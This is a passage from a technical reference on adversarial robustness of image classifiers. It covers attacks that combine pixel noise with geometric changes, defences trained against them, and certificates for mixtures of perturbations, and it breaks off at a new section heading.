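3. Test a fixed grid of β, such as 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1. If an image fails only within a range of β that is 0.05 wide, ten random draws find that range 40% of the time, and it takes about 45 draws to find it 90% of the time. The grid always has a value in it.
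4. Search for both parts together. For two kinds of noise, update each part using the gradient at the mixed image. For RT mixtures, optimise the noise separately for each rotation and shift.
5. Use several starting points at every β, some random and some made by averaging the best single perturbations.
6. Give the single attacks as many gradient steps as the split attack gets over the whole grid. Otherwise, a harder search may look like an effect of mixing.
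7. Run a gradient-free search on mixtures as well. If it breaks images that the gradient attack missed, the network may be masking its gradients.
8. Count an image as robust to the split budget only if it also withstands every single attack. Report how many images the split attack newly broke, and at which values of β.

Step 4 takes 21,000 gradient computations per image with 21 values of β, five starts and 100 updates for each kind of noise. An RT mixture needs a shortcut because optimising noise for all 775 transformations at every β would take about 1.6 million. One option is to evaluate all the transformations without noise, then add noise only to the ten with the smallest margins and a few random others, in case noise does more damage to those.

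For pixel noise, one more run can distinguish the effect of the pixel range from that of non-linearity. For each newly broken image, the tester searches only among weighted averages of two valid images, one from each noise ball. A linear classifier that withstands both kinds of noise also withstands all such averages, whatever the pixel range. If the network misclassifies one of these averages, and stronger attacks using either kind of noise alone still fail on the original image, non-linearity is the remaining explanation.

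## Attacks that use both budgets in full

A split-budget test assumes that an attacker who rotates an image further must add less noise. Rowe and colleagues reject this assumption. They support their objection with a set of images, each shown in its original form, after a rotation and shift, and after the same rotation and shift with l_inf noise added. The last two versions look the same to a person.

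The objection is persuasive for a rotation plus noise, but weaker for two kinds of pixel noise, which add up on the same pixels. Testing with both full budgets also can't show whether mixing itself does any harm. Suppose both attacks are l_inf noise of radius 0.3. An attacker with both full budgets can use noise of radius 0.6, and a classifier that withstands 0.3 may well fail, although the attacker has only used more of the same noise. With a shared budget, the radius is 0.3β + 0.3(1−β) = 0.3 at every split, so the attacker gains nothing from mixing.

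### A limit for linear classifiers

In Theorem 4.1, Rowe and colleagues use the two-class model with d features, including a strong feature x₀ that is always +1 or −1, and with η of at least 1/√d. The attacker first moves x₀ to any of N = d/8 positions, then adds l_inf noise of radius 2η. By the theorem, if d is at least 24, no linear classifier of the form sign(w·x), without a constant b, is right more than 50% of the time under this attack. Without an attack, a linear classifier can exceed 99% accuracy in the same model, for example when η = 3/√d.

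The proof assumes that some classifier beats 50% and takes the best one. Three lemmas then determine its weights:

- Every weight outside the attack's reach is zero. The noise reverses the weak features, so using one that x₀ can never reach does more harm than good.
- No weight within reach is zero. Otherwise the attacker could hide x₀ at that position, and every feature that the classifier still uses would point the wrong way on average.
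- All weights within reach are equal. Otherwise the attacker could move x₀ to the position with the smallest weight and leave the larger weights on reversed features.

The only candidate left is the classifier that adds up the N reachable features. Swaps don't affect it. When x₀ equals the label, this sum has an average margin of 1 − (N+1)η under the noise, with a standard deviation of √(N−1). As N grows, the reversed weak features outweigh x₀.

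The printed proof has a sign error at this step, which turns N+1 into N+3. The corrected calculation guarantees an accuracy of at most 50% when N+1 ≥ 1/η. For N = d/8 and η = 1/√d, this requires d ≥ 47 instead of 24. At d = 24, the sum of the three reachable features is right about 55% of the time if x₀ always matches the label, so the theorem as stated is false there. The error makes no difference for images, which have hundreds of pixels.

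The lemmas also have a smaller gap. They treat a feature that points the wrong way on average as always harmful, but such a feature also adds random variation, which can help a classifier that is wrong more often than right. The following direct argument, which is this reference's own, avoids both problems:

1. If x₀ equals the label, the attacker moves it to the reachable position with the smallest weight, w_i. The noise then shifts every feature by 2η in the harmful direction.
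2. After the noise, each weak feature with weight w_j lowers the average margin by at least η|w_j|.
3. If w_i is zero or negative, x₀ doesn't help either, so the average margin is at most zero.
4. If w_i is positive, x₀ contributes (1 − 2η)w_i. The other N−1 reachable features have weights of at least w_i, so together they take away at least (N−1)ηw_i. The average margin is at most w_i(1 − (N+1)η), which is zero or less when N+1 ≥ 1/η.
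5. If x₀ has the wrong sign, the attacker moves it to the position with the largest weight, and the same reasoning applies.
6. For a given x₀, the margin has a Gaussian distribution. Its mean is at most zero, so it is positive at most half the time.

A constant b doesn't help, because it raises the margin in one class by as much as it lowers the margin in the other, and the average accuracy over the two classes stays at or below 50%.

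The theorem's N = d/8 is large compared with the number of positions attacks use in experiments. This is 98 positions for a 28 by 28 pixel image and 128 for a 32 by 32 pixel image, while shifts of up to 3 pixels give only 49. But the corrected condition is much easier to meet. At η = 1/√d it requires only N ≥ √d − 1, which is 27 positions for the smaller image and 31 for the larger, so the usual 49 shifts are enough.

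### What remains under a shared budget

Rowe and colleagues prove nothing about shared budgets, but two obvious classifiers also fail under them. The classifier with equal weights on all reachable positions fails against noise alone whenever N+1 ≥ 1/η. The classifier sign(x₀) fails if N > 4. One swap uses 2/N of the budget, and the attacker can use the rest for noise. The weak feature swapped into position 0 then has a mean of (4/N − 1)η in the direction of the label, which is negative. An attacker who can see the features hardly needs the noise, because about half of the weak features within reach already have the wrong sign.

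The direct argument can also be extended to all linear classifiers, though it then needs more positions. Suppose the attacker uses k of the N positions and has noise of radius 2η(1 − k/N) left. If the smallest weight among those k positions is w_i > 0, the average margin is at most

w_i(1 − η − ηk(1 − 2k/N)).

The best choice is k = N/4, which makes the bound zero or less if N ≥ 8(1/η − 1). The table compares the conditions for η = 1/√d.

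| | 28 by 28 pixels | 32 by 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| N in Theorem 4.1 | 98 | 128 |
| N that is enough with full budgets | 27 | 31 |
| N that is enough with a shared budget | 216 | 248 |
| Positions within ±3 pixels | 49 | 49 |

With a shared budget, the argument therefore requires shifts of up to 7 pixels on the smaller image and 8 on the larger. With only 49 positions, it works if η is at least about 0.14, but at that strength the pooled weak features predict the label almost perfectly. These numbers are probably higher than necessary, because the attacker in the argument ignores the values of the weak features when choosing a swap.

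Neither version shows that combining the attacks lowers accuracy much more than using them separately. When the noise is 2η, the union adversary may already leave little accuracy. With α = 2 and 49 positions, no classifier, linear or not, can exceed about 57.5% accuracy against the union, by Tramèr and Boneh's estimate.

### Training networks against full-budget composition

The theorem doesn't cover non-linear classifiers, so Rowe and colleagues also trained image networks in 2022. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training from 2019 that separates accuracy from stability:

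minimise over f: E[ L(f(x), y) + λ · max over x′ in A(x) of KL(f(x), f(x′)) ].

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unchanged image. In the second, A(x) is the set of images the attack can produce from x, and KL measures how much the network's predicted probabilities on x′ differ from those on x. A larger weight λ favours stability over accuracy on unchanged images.

They trained five versions of each network, which differ in how they choose x′:

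- Noise only: a gradient attack looks for the worst l_inf noise.
- RT only: the training code draws ten random rotations and shifts and keeps the one with the highest loss.
- Union: the code runs both of these attacks and keeps whichever changes the predictions more.
- Composition: the code picks the worst of ten rotations and shifts, then runs the noise attack on the rotated image.
- Alternating (the paper's name is TRADES-All): for each image, the code picks noise, an RT attack or their composition at random, with equal probability.

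The rotation and shift limits are the usual ±30° and ±3 pixels, and the noise radius is 0.3 on MNIST and 0.031 (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10. For testing, the RT attack searches a grid of 300 transformations (12 angles, each with 5 by 5 shifts), and Adaptive AutoAttack, a strong gradient-based attack, generates the noise. The table gives accuracies in per cent for λ = 6.

| Data set | Trained on | No attack | Noise | RT | Union | Both in full |
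|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | noise | 84.9 | 53.0 | 18.5 | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| | RT | 94.9 | 0.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | union | 84.7 | 50.7 | 77.4 | 49.9 | 14.3 |
| | composition | 82.8 | 39.8 | 68.0 | 38.6 | 19.4 |
| | alternating | 83.7 | 49.5 | 76.0 | 49.2 | 35.3 |
| MNIST | noise | 99.5 | 92.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| | RT | 99.4 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | union | 99.2 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 44.5 |
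| | composition | 98.2 | 90.6 | 92.2 | 88.3 | 58.2 |
| | alternating | 98.7 | 92.2 | 93.6 | 90.3 | 61.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the union-trained network's robust accuracy falls from 49.86% against the union to 14.25% against full-budget composition, a relative loss of 71%. The alternating network's falls from 49.17% to 35.33%, a relative loss of 28%. On MNIST, the union-trained network's accuracy falls from 91.25% to 44.52% and the alternating network's from 90.33% to 61.74%. Two networks with almost equal accuracy against the union can therefore differ by more than 20 points when the attacker combines the perturbations.

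These losses are larger than those from the 2019 split-budget attacks, which were 25% on MNIST and 15% on CIFAR-10. But Rowe and colleagues trained their networks differently, used a larger noise radius on CIFAR-10, and didn't test a split attack. Their results therefore don't separate the effect of mixing perturbations from that of greater total strength.

Surprisingly, on CIFAR-10 the network trained only on compositions does worse against them than the alternating one. Its accuracy is lower in every column, so it isn't trading robustness to single attacks for robustness to their combination. Rowe and colleagues suggest that training on one kind of attack alone may strike a poor balance. Another possibility is that the composed images are too hard to learn from without easier ones alongside. Raising λ from 3 to 6 lowered this network's accuracy against composition from 25.8% to 19.4%. On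 MNIST, the composition-trained network was ahead of the alternating one at λ = 1 (55.6% to 49.5%) and about level at λ = 3, so the advantage of alternating is not consistent. Each result comes from a single training run, and all runs used the same random seed.

Alternating is also faster. Training on CIFAR-10 this way took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 47 for compositions and 50 for the union, because it runs each kind of attack on only two thirds of the images.

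To find out why the alternating network is robust, Rowe and colleagues measured how much each network's outputs change on 128 CIFAR-10 images. The outputs of networks trained normally or on RT attacks hardly change under small rotations and shifts, but these networks have almost no accuracy against the composition because noise alone makes them fail. Of the networks trained with noise, the alternating one has the outputs that change least under rotations and shifts. This fits the idea that a network needs to be stable under both noise and rotations and shifts, but a comparison of six networks can't show that this stability causes the robustness.

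### How strong the composed attack is

The accuracies in the last column are upper bounds, and probably loose ones. The attack chooses the rotation and shift that do the most damage without noise, keeps them fixed, and only then looks for the noise. But another rotation may leave the image more vulnerable to noise. For example:

| Rotation | Margin after rotation | Loss from noise | Final margin |
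|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The attack picks rotation A because A leaves the smaller margin before noise, and it reports the image as robust. An attacker who tried noise on both rotations would have found the misclassification at B. Training used the same shortcut, so the composition-trained network may rarely have been trained on the worst combinations.

A full search would optimise the noise for each of the 300 transformations. At 20 steps each, this would take 6,000 gradient computations per image instead of 20. Running the noise attack on only the ten most damaging transformations would take 200 computations and would catch cases like the one above.

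Rowe and colleagues also tested each network with ordinary projected gradient descent, a simpler noise attack, and the results show how much a better search can matter. On the union-trained MNIST network, switching from this attack to Adaptive AutoAttack lowers accuracy against noise alone by 3 points, from 95.5% to 92.5%, but lowers accuracy against the composition by 25 points, from 70.0% to 44.5%. On CIFAR-10 the differences are 4 and 6 points, respectively. After a damaging rotation, many MNIST images apparently have so little margin left that a slightly better noise attack is enough to break them. A better choice of rotation might therefore lower the figures considerably further.

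### Noise on top of a grid of rotations

Engstrom and colleagues had already combined noise with rotations and shifts at full budgets, in a paper that first appeared in 2017. They ran a gradient attack with various noise radii under three conditions: on the original image, after a random rotation and shift, and with a grid search for the transformation that does the most harm when combined with the noise. Because this search takes the noise into account, it is stronger by design than the 2022 attack. They report that the combined attacks reduce accuracy roughly additively, but they give the results only as curves.

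They take this and the failure of noise-trained networks against rotations as evidence that the two kinds of robustness are largely independent. For instance, their noise-trained MNIST network kept 1.2% accuracy against the full grid of rotations and shifts, while an ordinary network kept 26.0%.

Even if a combined attack lowers accuracy by the sum of the drops from its two parts, it may not break any image that withstands each part alone. Suppose a network classifies 90% of images correctly, noise breaks 20% of all images, and rotations break a different 30%. A union adversary, which applies either noise or a rotation to each image but never both, then leaves 40% accuracy. If a network's accuracy is C without an attack and a and b under two separate attacks, its accuracy against the union is at least a + b − C. A combined accuracy below this value proves that some images withstand each attack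 alone but fail under both. Otherwise, proving this requires measuring accuracy against the union separately. The test assumes that the searches for single attacks were thorough, since a weak search would make a and b too high.

### Joint adversarial training

*Joint Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) combined noise with a different geometric change, in which every pixel moves by its own small amount in its own direction. Together these movements form a flow field, and none may exceed 0.3 pixels, about 1% of the image's width. The field can bend an edge locally but can't turn a whole object. The attacker warps the image with the flow and then adds l_inf noise with a budget of 8 colour steps, so both budgets apply in full.

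To find the two changes, they alternate between them. Each step has two passes through the network:

1. Compute how the loss on the current attacked image depends on the flow, move each arrow a fixed distance in the harmful direction, and shorten any arrow that exceeds the limit.
2. Warp the original image with the new flow, add the current noise, and compute the gradient again. Update the noise with it and cut the noise back to its radius.

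Because each update takes the other change into account, the attack can revise the flow after it has found some noise, which the attack of Rowe and colleagues can't do with its rotation. Zhang and Wang trained networks with this double-pass method and with two simpler ones, then tested them all with the double-pass attack on CIFAR-10. Double-pass training gave 53.1% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for training that ran the flow attack and then the noise attack as separate modules, and 23.8% for a single pass that updated both changes from the same gradient.

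The next table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent. Each test attack uses 20 steps. "Several steps" and "one step" describe the attack used in training. The one-step networks also use a form of label smoothing, which means training on slightly less confident labels. The last column is a + b − C, or zero where that is negative.

| Trained on | Training attack | No attack | Noise | Flow | Both in full | Lowest possible union |
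|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| noise | several steps | 85.7 | 44.9 | 45.6 | 11.6 | 4.8 |
| flow | several steps | 91.0 | 18.7 | 70.8 | 13.4 | 0 |
| both | several steps | 76.4 | 50.4 | 60.2 | 29.6 | 34.2 |
| noise | one step | 91.1 | 58.4 | 53.7 | 35.8 | 21.0 |
| flow | one step | 94.1 | 35.8 | 65.7 | 30.5 | 7.4 |
| both | one step | 92.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 53.1 | 39.9 |

Training on both changes gives the highest accuracy against the joint attack in each group. Zhang and Wang found the same on two other data sets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, joint training raised accuracy against the joint attack from 14.5%, for the better of two noise-trained networks, to 26.6%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it raised accuracy from 35.0% to 38.8%.

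But they never measured the union, which is the accuracy when an image must withstand both attacks run separately. For most of these networks, it's therefore unclear whether the joint attack does more than the two separate attacks. On CIFAR-10, only the multi-step network trained on both changes has a joint-attack accuracy below the lowest possible union, by 4.6 points. On SVHN, a noise-trained network falls 11 points below it. That network's accuracy is 93.9% without an attack, 47.9% under noise, 76.7% under flow and 19.7% under both. In these two cases, some images seem to withstand each attack alone and fail only when the attacker combines them.

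The best CIFAR-10 results are also too high. When Zhang and Wang raised the number of noise steps from 20 to 100, the accuracy of their main network fell from 64.0% to 52.7%. A joint attacker can leave the flow at zero and use noise alone, so the network's true accuracy against the joint attack can't exceed 52.7%, which is below the reported 53.1%. A joint attack with 100 steps would probably reduce accuracy to well below 52.7%.

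The drop suggests that the training partly masked the network's gradients. Another warning sign is that the one-pass network's accuracy rose from 91.8% on unchanged images to 95.5% under a one-step noise attack. An attack that raises accuracy is following misleading gradients. The networks trained with smaller noise radii of 2 to 6 colour steps show less of this problem, losing only 0.4 to 1.3 points when the test went from 20 to 100 steps. They were also more accurate against the 20-step joint attack at full budgets, reaching up to 62.8%.

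The order of the changes also affects accuracy. The main network, which trained on images with the flow applied before the noise, kept 53.1% accuracy when the attack used the same order but 48.5% when the attack applied the noise first. A network trained with the order reversed kept 59.8% and 62.1% against the same two attacks, respectively.

### Why flow results may not apply to rotations

Networks respond differently to a small flow field and a large rotation, though both are geometric changes. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (Sun, Li and Lin, 2021) trained networks against noise of increasing strength and tested them on flow and RT attacks, one at a time. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256 (a set of larger photographs), robustness to flow rose with robustness to noise, while robustness to RT attacks tended to fall.

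On CIFAR-10, noise training raised accuracy against flow attacks from 9% to 72% but lowered it against RT attacks from 57% to 19%, averaged over several strengths of each attack. Sun and colleagues explain this with maps of the pixels that most affect each network's output. These pixels are concentrated around the outlines of objects after training on noise or flow attacks, but spread over more of the image after training on RT attacks. The RT accuracies may be too high, because Sun and colleagues searched for rotations by following the gradient, a method that had failed badly for Engstrom and colleagues.

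If this pattern holds more widely, a defence against noise also gives partial protection against flow attacks but leaves a network exposed to rotations. Joint training could then be easier for noise and flow than for noise and rotations. Sun and colleagues combined flow with rotations, shifts and other affine changes in one attack, each up to its own limit, but never added noise. The experiments with noise also differ in their networks, training methods and test attacks, so the accuracies from 2019 and 2022 don't show which combination is harder to defend against.

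## Certificates for mixtures of pixel noise

Attacks give only upper bounds on robust accuracy, so proving that no split of the budget can change a classifier's prediction requires a certificate. For two kinds of pixel noise, this means proving that the prediction stays the same throughout the convex hull of the two noise balls. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, showed how to prove this for ReLU networks from l_1 and l_inf distances alone, though their goal was to guarantee robustness in all the l_p norms between those two.

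### From two balls to their hull

The argument treats each neuron as a linear classifier. As long as no neuron switches on or off, neuron j receives v_j·x + a_j, a linear function of the image x, and it switches when this crosses zero. The proof then has five steps:

1. For each neuron, compute the l_1 and l_inf distances from x to the switching boundary, in the same way as for a linear classifier's boundary.
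2. For each wrong class, compute the same distances to the decision boundary, where that class would overtake the correct one if the network stayed linear.
3. Let ρ_1 be the smallest of all the l_1 distances and ρ_inf the smallest of all the l_inf distances. No boundary of either kind cuts through the l_1 ball of radius ρ_1 or the l_inf ball of radius ρ_inf.
4. Every boundary is flat. Both balls therefore lie on the same side of it, and so does their hull.
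5. Throughout the hull, the network follows a single linear formula, and that formula gives the correct class the highest score.

For example, suppose a neuron's input is 2, and the weights in v_j have a largest absolute value of 1 and an absolute sum of 20. The attacker can lower the input by up to 1 with l_1 noise of radius 1, or by up to 1.6 with l_inf noise of radius 0.08. Any split of the budget between the two lowers it by at most 1.6, so the neuron stays on.

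This certificate covers the shared-budget adversary whenever ε_1 is below ρ_1 and ε_inf is below ρ_inf. Separate proofs for the two balls would not be enough, because they allow a misclassified disc between the balls, as in the earlier example. The linear region extends across this gap, so it rules out such a disc.

The limited range of pixel values does not invalidate a certificate for the whole l_1 ball, because the certificate covers impossible pixel values as well as possible ones. In the earlier five-pixel example, the worst split lowered the margin by 4.6, while such a certificate would have required a margin above 6, so any certificate of this kind would also have covered that split.

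### The largest l_p ball inside the hull

Croce and Hein also calculate how much robustness in other norms the hull guarantees. If neither ball contains the other, the largest l_p ball that fits inside the hull has radius

ε_1 / (ε_1/ε_inf − α + α^q)^(1/q),

where α is the fractional part of ε_1/ε_inf. The largest l_p ball inside the union has radius

(ε_inf^p + (ε_1 − ε_inf)^p / (d−1)^(p−1))^(1/p),

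where d is the number of pixels. Take ε_1 = 1, ε_inf = 0.1 and d = 784, as for an MNIST image. The ratio ε_1/ε_inf is 10, so α = 0, and with p = q = 2 the radii are

- hull: 1/√10 ≈ 0.316;
- union: √(0.01 + 0.81/783) ≈ 0.105.

To leave the union with as little l_2 noise as possible, an attacker changes one pixel by slightly more than 0.1 and each of the others by about 0.001. The first change breaks the l_inf limit, and the others bring the total just above the l_1 limit. Leaving the hull takes more l_2 noise, such as changing ten pixels by slightly more than 0.1 each.

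The formula comes from linear classifiers like the one with weight 1 on each of those ten pixels and 0 elsewhere. The l_1 attack reduces this classifier's margin by 1, and the l_inf attack reduces it by 10 × 0.1 = 1. If the classifier's margin is exactly 1, its boundary touches both balls and so runs along a face of the hull. When ε_1/ε_inf isn't a whole number, one more pixel has weight α.

The union radius shrinks as the number of pixels d grows, while the hull radius doesn't depend on d. For l_2 noise, the hull radius is at most about 3.8 times the union radius at MNIST size and 5.3 times at CIFAR-10 size. The ratio is greatest when ε_1/ε_inf is close to √d.

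As with the CIFAR-10 budgets, much of the hull lies outside this l_2 ball. An even split of the budget can move one pixel by 0.55 and every other pixel by 0.05, a perturbation with an l_2 norm of about 1.5.

### Training networks with larger linear regions

In ordinary networks, the linear regions are far too small for useful budgets, as Lee and colleagues' measurements showed. Croce and Hein therefore add a penalty to the training loss, which they call MMR-Universal. It extends a regulariser from *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018), which enlarges the regions in one chosen norm. For each training image, the new penalty is

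(1/k) Σ [ λ_1 max(0, 1 − d_1,i/γ_1) + λ_inf max(0, 1 − d_inf,i/γ_inf) ],

summed over the k nearest switching boundaries in each norm, plus the same average over all the decision boundaries. Here d_1,i is the l_1 distance to the i-th nearest boundary, and d_inf,i is the corresponding l_inf distance. The constants λ_1 and λ_inf set the weight of each norm.

With γ_1 = 1, a boundary at an l_1 distance of 0.4 adds 0.6λ_1 to the loss. A boundary at a distance of 1 or more adds nothing, so training pushes boundaries outward only until they reach the target distance. If an image is misclassified, its distance to the boundary is negative and adds more than λ_1. The best values of γ were usually one to two times the budget used in testing.

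The certificate depends only on the nearest boundary, but the penalty starts with the nearest 20% of boundaries and narrows to the nearest 5% during training. According to Croce and Hein, pushing many boundaries at once enlarges the regions faster. It also affects neighbouring regions, which helps verifiers that search beyond the region containing x.

They trained small convolutional networks on four data sets, including Fashion-MNIST (greyscale clothing) and GTS (German traffic signs). The table gives error rates in per cent. "Attacked" is the share of test images on which at least one attack succeeded, and "not certified" is the share for which the verifiers could not prove robustness to all three kinds of noise. The true error rate against the union lies between the two. The last column gives the lowest "not certified" rate among ten other training methods.

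| Data set | ε_1 | ε_2 | ε_inf | No attack | Attacked | Not certified | Not certified, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 12.4 | 20.8 | 99.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 18.6 | 43.5 | 52.9 | 86.8 |
| GTS | 3 | 0.2 | 4/255 | 16.0 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 80.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.1 | 2/255 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 64.6 | 98.0 |

Training for certificates in one norm produced almost no certificates in the others. One MNIST network trained for l_inf certificates had a certified l_inf error of only 4.4%, but the verifier could not certify any image against l_1 or l_2 noise. The network probably resisted much of that noise, since l_1 attacks broke only 3.6% of the images and l_2 attacks only 2.8%.

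However, MMR-Universal had a higher attacked error on MNIST (12.4%) than adversarial training on all three kinds of noise (4.9%), although adversarial training certified no images. On CIFAR-10, MMR-Universal misclassified 47% of images without any attack, compared with 23% for ordinary training. The budgets are also small, with an l_1 radius of 2 on CIFAR-10, while tests with attacks usually use 12.

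### Why the reported certificates cover only the union

The theorem gives a certificate for the hull, but the error rates in the table come from two general verifiers, which Croce and Hein used to certify more images because they are not limited to a single linear region. They checked the l_1, l_2 and l_inf balls separately and counted an image as certified if all three checks succeeded. The 20.8% on MNIST is therefore an upper bound on the error against the union, and the error against a shared budget could be higher. The attacked error is a lower bound for both.

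Both verifiers could check the hull directly (this is this reference's observation, not the paper's). One, by Wong and Kolter, encloses each layer's possible outputs using linear bounds. The worst value of a linear function over the hull is the larger of its worst values over the two balls. At each layer, the verifier would therefore compute one bound for l_1 noise and one for l_inf noise, and carry the weaker one to the next layer. It would probably certify fewer images than the separate checks, because the neurons can take a wider range of values over the hull.

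The other verifier solves the problem exactly with mixed-integer programming, an optimisation method in which some variables must be whole numbers. This method can handle the shared-budget set because the limits Σ|r₁,i| ≤ βε_1 and max |r₂,i| ≤ (1−β)ε_inf can be written as linear constraints, even when the solver chooses β. However, speed is an obstacle because Croce and Hein report that the simplifications that make the method practical work only for l_inf noise.

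### A certificate from Lipschitz bounds

A limit on how fast the margin can change is enough for a hull certificate, even if the network is nonlinear. The derivation below is this reference's own.

Suppose that whenever an attacker moves from one point of the hull to another by a step s, the margin changes by at most L_1‖s‖_1 and also by at most L_inf‖s‖_inf. Numbers such as L_1 and L_inf are called Lipschitz constants. Take any split, with r₁ from the l_1 ball and r₂ from the l_inf ball:

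1. Moving from x to x + βr₁ lowers the margin by at most βL_1ε_1.
2. Moving on from there to x + βr₁ + (1−β)r₂ lowers it by at most (1−β)L_infε_inf.
3. The total is a weighted average of L_1ε_1 and L_infε_inf, so it can't exceed the larger of the two.

Every split therefore fails if the margin at x is greater than max(L_1ε_1, L_infε_inf). With L_1 = 2, ε_1 = 1, L_inf = 15 and ε_inf = 0.1, the two terms are 2 and 1.5, so every split fails at a margin of 2.5. An even split, for example, can lower the margin by at most 1.75. The same proof works for any other pair of norms.

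For a linear classifier, L_1 is the largest absolute weight and L_inf is the sum of the absolute weights, so the bound equals the exact margin loss given earlier. For a network, the slopes of the margin replace the weights, and L_1 and L_inf are the largest values these quantities reach anywhere on the hull. A network with many linear regions can still be certified, as long as the margin is not too steep in any of them.

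Two Lipschitz certificates for the same network combine into a certificate for all mixtures, because a Lipschitz bound on the hull also limits how much the network's output can change between the balls. Exhaustive checks of the separate balls do not give such a certificate, because they would miss the misclassified disc, as would Lipschitz constants measured only inside each ball. Limiting the change from x itself is also not enough, because step 2 starts from an image that already contains noise.

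Many deterministic l_2 certificates use the Lipschitz constants of networks designed for that norm alone. An l_2 constant L_2 still bounds the constants for other norms, since L_1 is at most L_2 and L_inf is at most √d·L_2. On CIFAR-10, an l_inf radius of 8/255 then requires a margin of 1.74L_2, while the usual l_2 radius of 0.5 requires only 0.5L_2. Mixtures of that l_inf noise with l_1 noise of radius 1 therefore require a margin about 3.5 times as large as the l_2 certificate does.

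Lipschitz bounds also appear in randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) introduces a certified radius based on local Lipschitz continuity. Such local constants would combine across norms only if they held over the whole hull and came from the same smoothed classifier.

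### Newer certificates for several norms

*Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) smooths the same network twice, once with Gaussian noise, which suits l_2 certificates, and once with uniform noise, which suits l_1 certificates. If the two smoothed classifiers agree on a label, the combined classifier returns it and takes the larger certified radius in each norm. If only one is confident, the combined classifier uses that one's label and radii. If they disagree, it gives no answer.

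For one CIFAR-10 network, adding the uniform noise raised the average certified l_1 radius from 0.742 to 0.783 and left the l_2 radius at 0.742. These guarantees cover the union of the l_1 and l_2 balls and hold with high probability. The Lipschitz argument doesn't extend them to mixtures, because the two radii can come from different classifiers. Even an attack within one of the radii may make the classifiers disagree, and the combination then returns no label.

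In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) propose CURE, which they describe as the first deterministic framework for certified training in several norms. It builds on interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value each neuron can take when the input varies within a small box. If the correct class's lowest score is above every other class's highest score, the network classifies every input in that box correctly.

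For each training image, CURE searches for a damaging l_2 perturbation and a damaging l_inf perturbation, then propagates a small box around each. An additional term, bound alignment, pulls the score bounds for the two kinds of noise closer together on images the network can already certify for one of them. The aim is to certify the same images in both norms, because an image certified in only one does not count as certified for their union.

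The table gives the certified accuracy, in per cent, against the union of l_1, l_2 and l_inf noise. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

| Data set | ε_1 | ε_2 | ε_inf | Trained on l_inf only | Best version of CURE | Same version, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 38.5 | 70.5 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.5 | 8/255 | 3.5 | 29.3 | 40.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 72/255 | 36/255 | 1/255 | 12.9 | 23.5 | 30.5 |

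These certificates cover the union because the final verification again checks each kind of noise separately. The CIFAR-10 figure isn't comparable with MMR-Universal's 35.4%, since CURE uses a larger l_inf budget and a smaller l_1 budget.

### Newer defences without certificates

Adversarial training reaches higher accuracies at larger budgets, but without a proof of robustness. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) starts from a network that is robust in one norm and fine-tunes it on the two strongest kinds of noise. On images that the network classifies correctly under the first kind, an extra loss term pulls its predictions under the second kind toward those under the first. This preserves more of the existing robustness during fine-tuning. With budgets of 12 for l_1, 0.5 for l_2 and 8/255 for l_inf, the best CIFAR-10 network kept 53.3% accuracy against the union of the three. On ImageNet, the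 best result was 29.1%.

*S2O* (2026) adds a regulariser based on the network's weight statistics to Jiang and Singh's method. It reports the highest union accuracy so far for a small CIFAR-10 network at two sets of budgets. A network with good union accuracy can still be weak against one norm. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) compared 30 defences and found that one trained on l_1, l_2 and l_inf noise ranked near the top against l_1 noise but only 15th against l_inf noise.

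None of these results measures accuracy on the whole hull, but one experiment tests part of it. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* fine-tuned the same CIFAR-10 network on l_1 and l_inf noise with several pairs of budgets. All the pairs had the same product, so the largest l_2 ball inside the hull always had a radius of about 0.61. The largest l_2 ball inside the union varied from 0.13 to 0.44. If robustness stopped at the edge of the union, the networks' accuracy under l_2 noise should have varied too, but the curves were similar for all pairs. This is good evidence that robustness extends some way into the hull, though it doesn't rule out failures under mixtures outside the l_2 ball.

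Some newer defences send each image to a specialised part of the network, so their accuracy against the union may be less informative about mixtures. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026; a different pair from the one that wrote *Joint Adversarial Training*) start with one network trained on l_1 noise and another trained on l_inf noise. They train a curve of intermediate networks between the two and take specialists from it. In selected layers, a router picks one specialist for each input. Union accuracy was 2.4 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 points higher on ImageNet-100 than with the best earlier method they tested.

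Zhang and Wang recognise that an attacker might steer the router toward a vulnerable specialist, so they admit only specialists with some robustness to every norm. But they train and test against the union, so this precaution doesn't cover mixtures.

*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) trains a classifier to recognise the type of attack from its frequency spectrum, then sends the image to the specialist for that type. On CIFAR-100, this gave 13.6% accuracy against l_inf noise and 37.4% against a colour-changing attack, compared with 25.5% and 2.9% for a network trained with RAMP.

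This design resembles the classifier in Tramèr and Boneh's footnote, which chooses between a noise specialist and a rotation specialist. An attacker who combines half the noise with half the colour change could send the image to a specialist that handles only one of them. Xie and colleagues report accuracy against each attack separately and the average of these accuracies, which can't reveal this weakness.

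## Certificates for geometric changes combined with pixel noise

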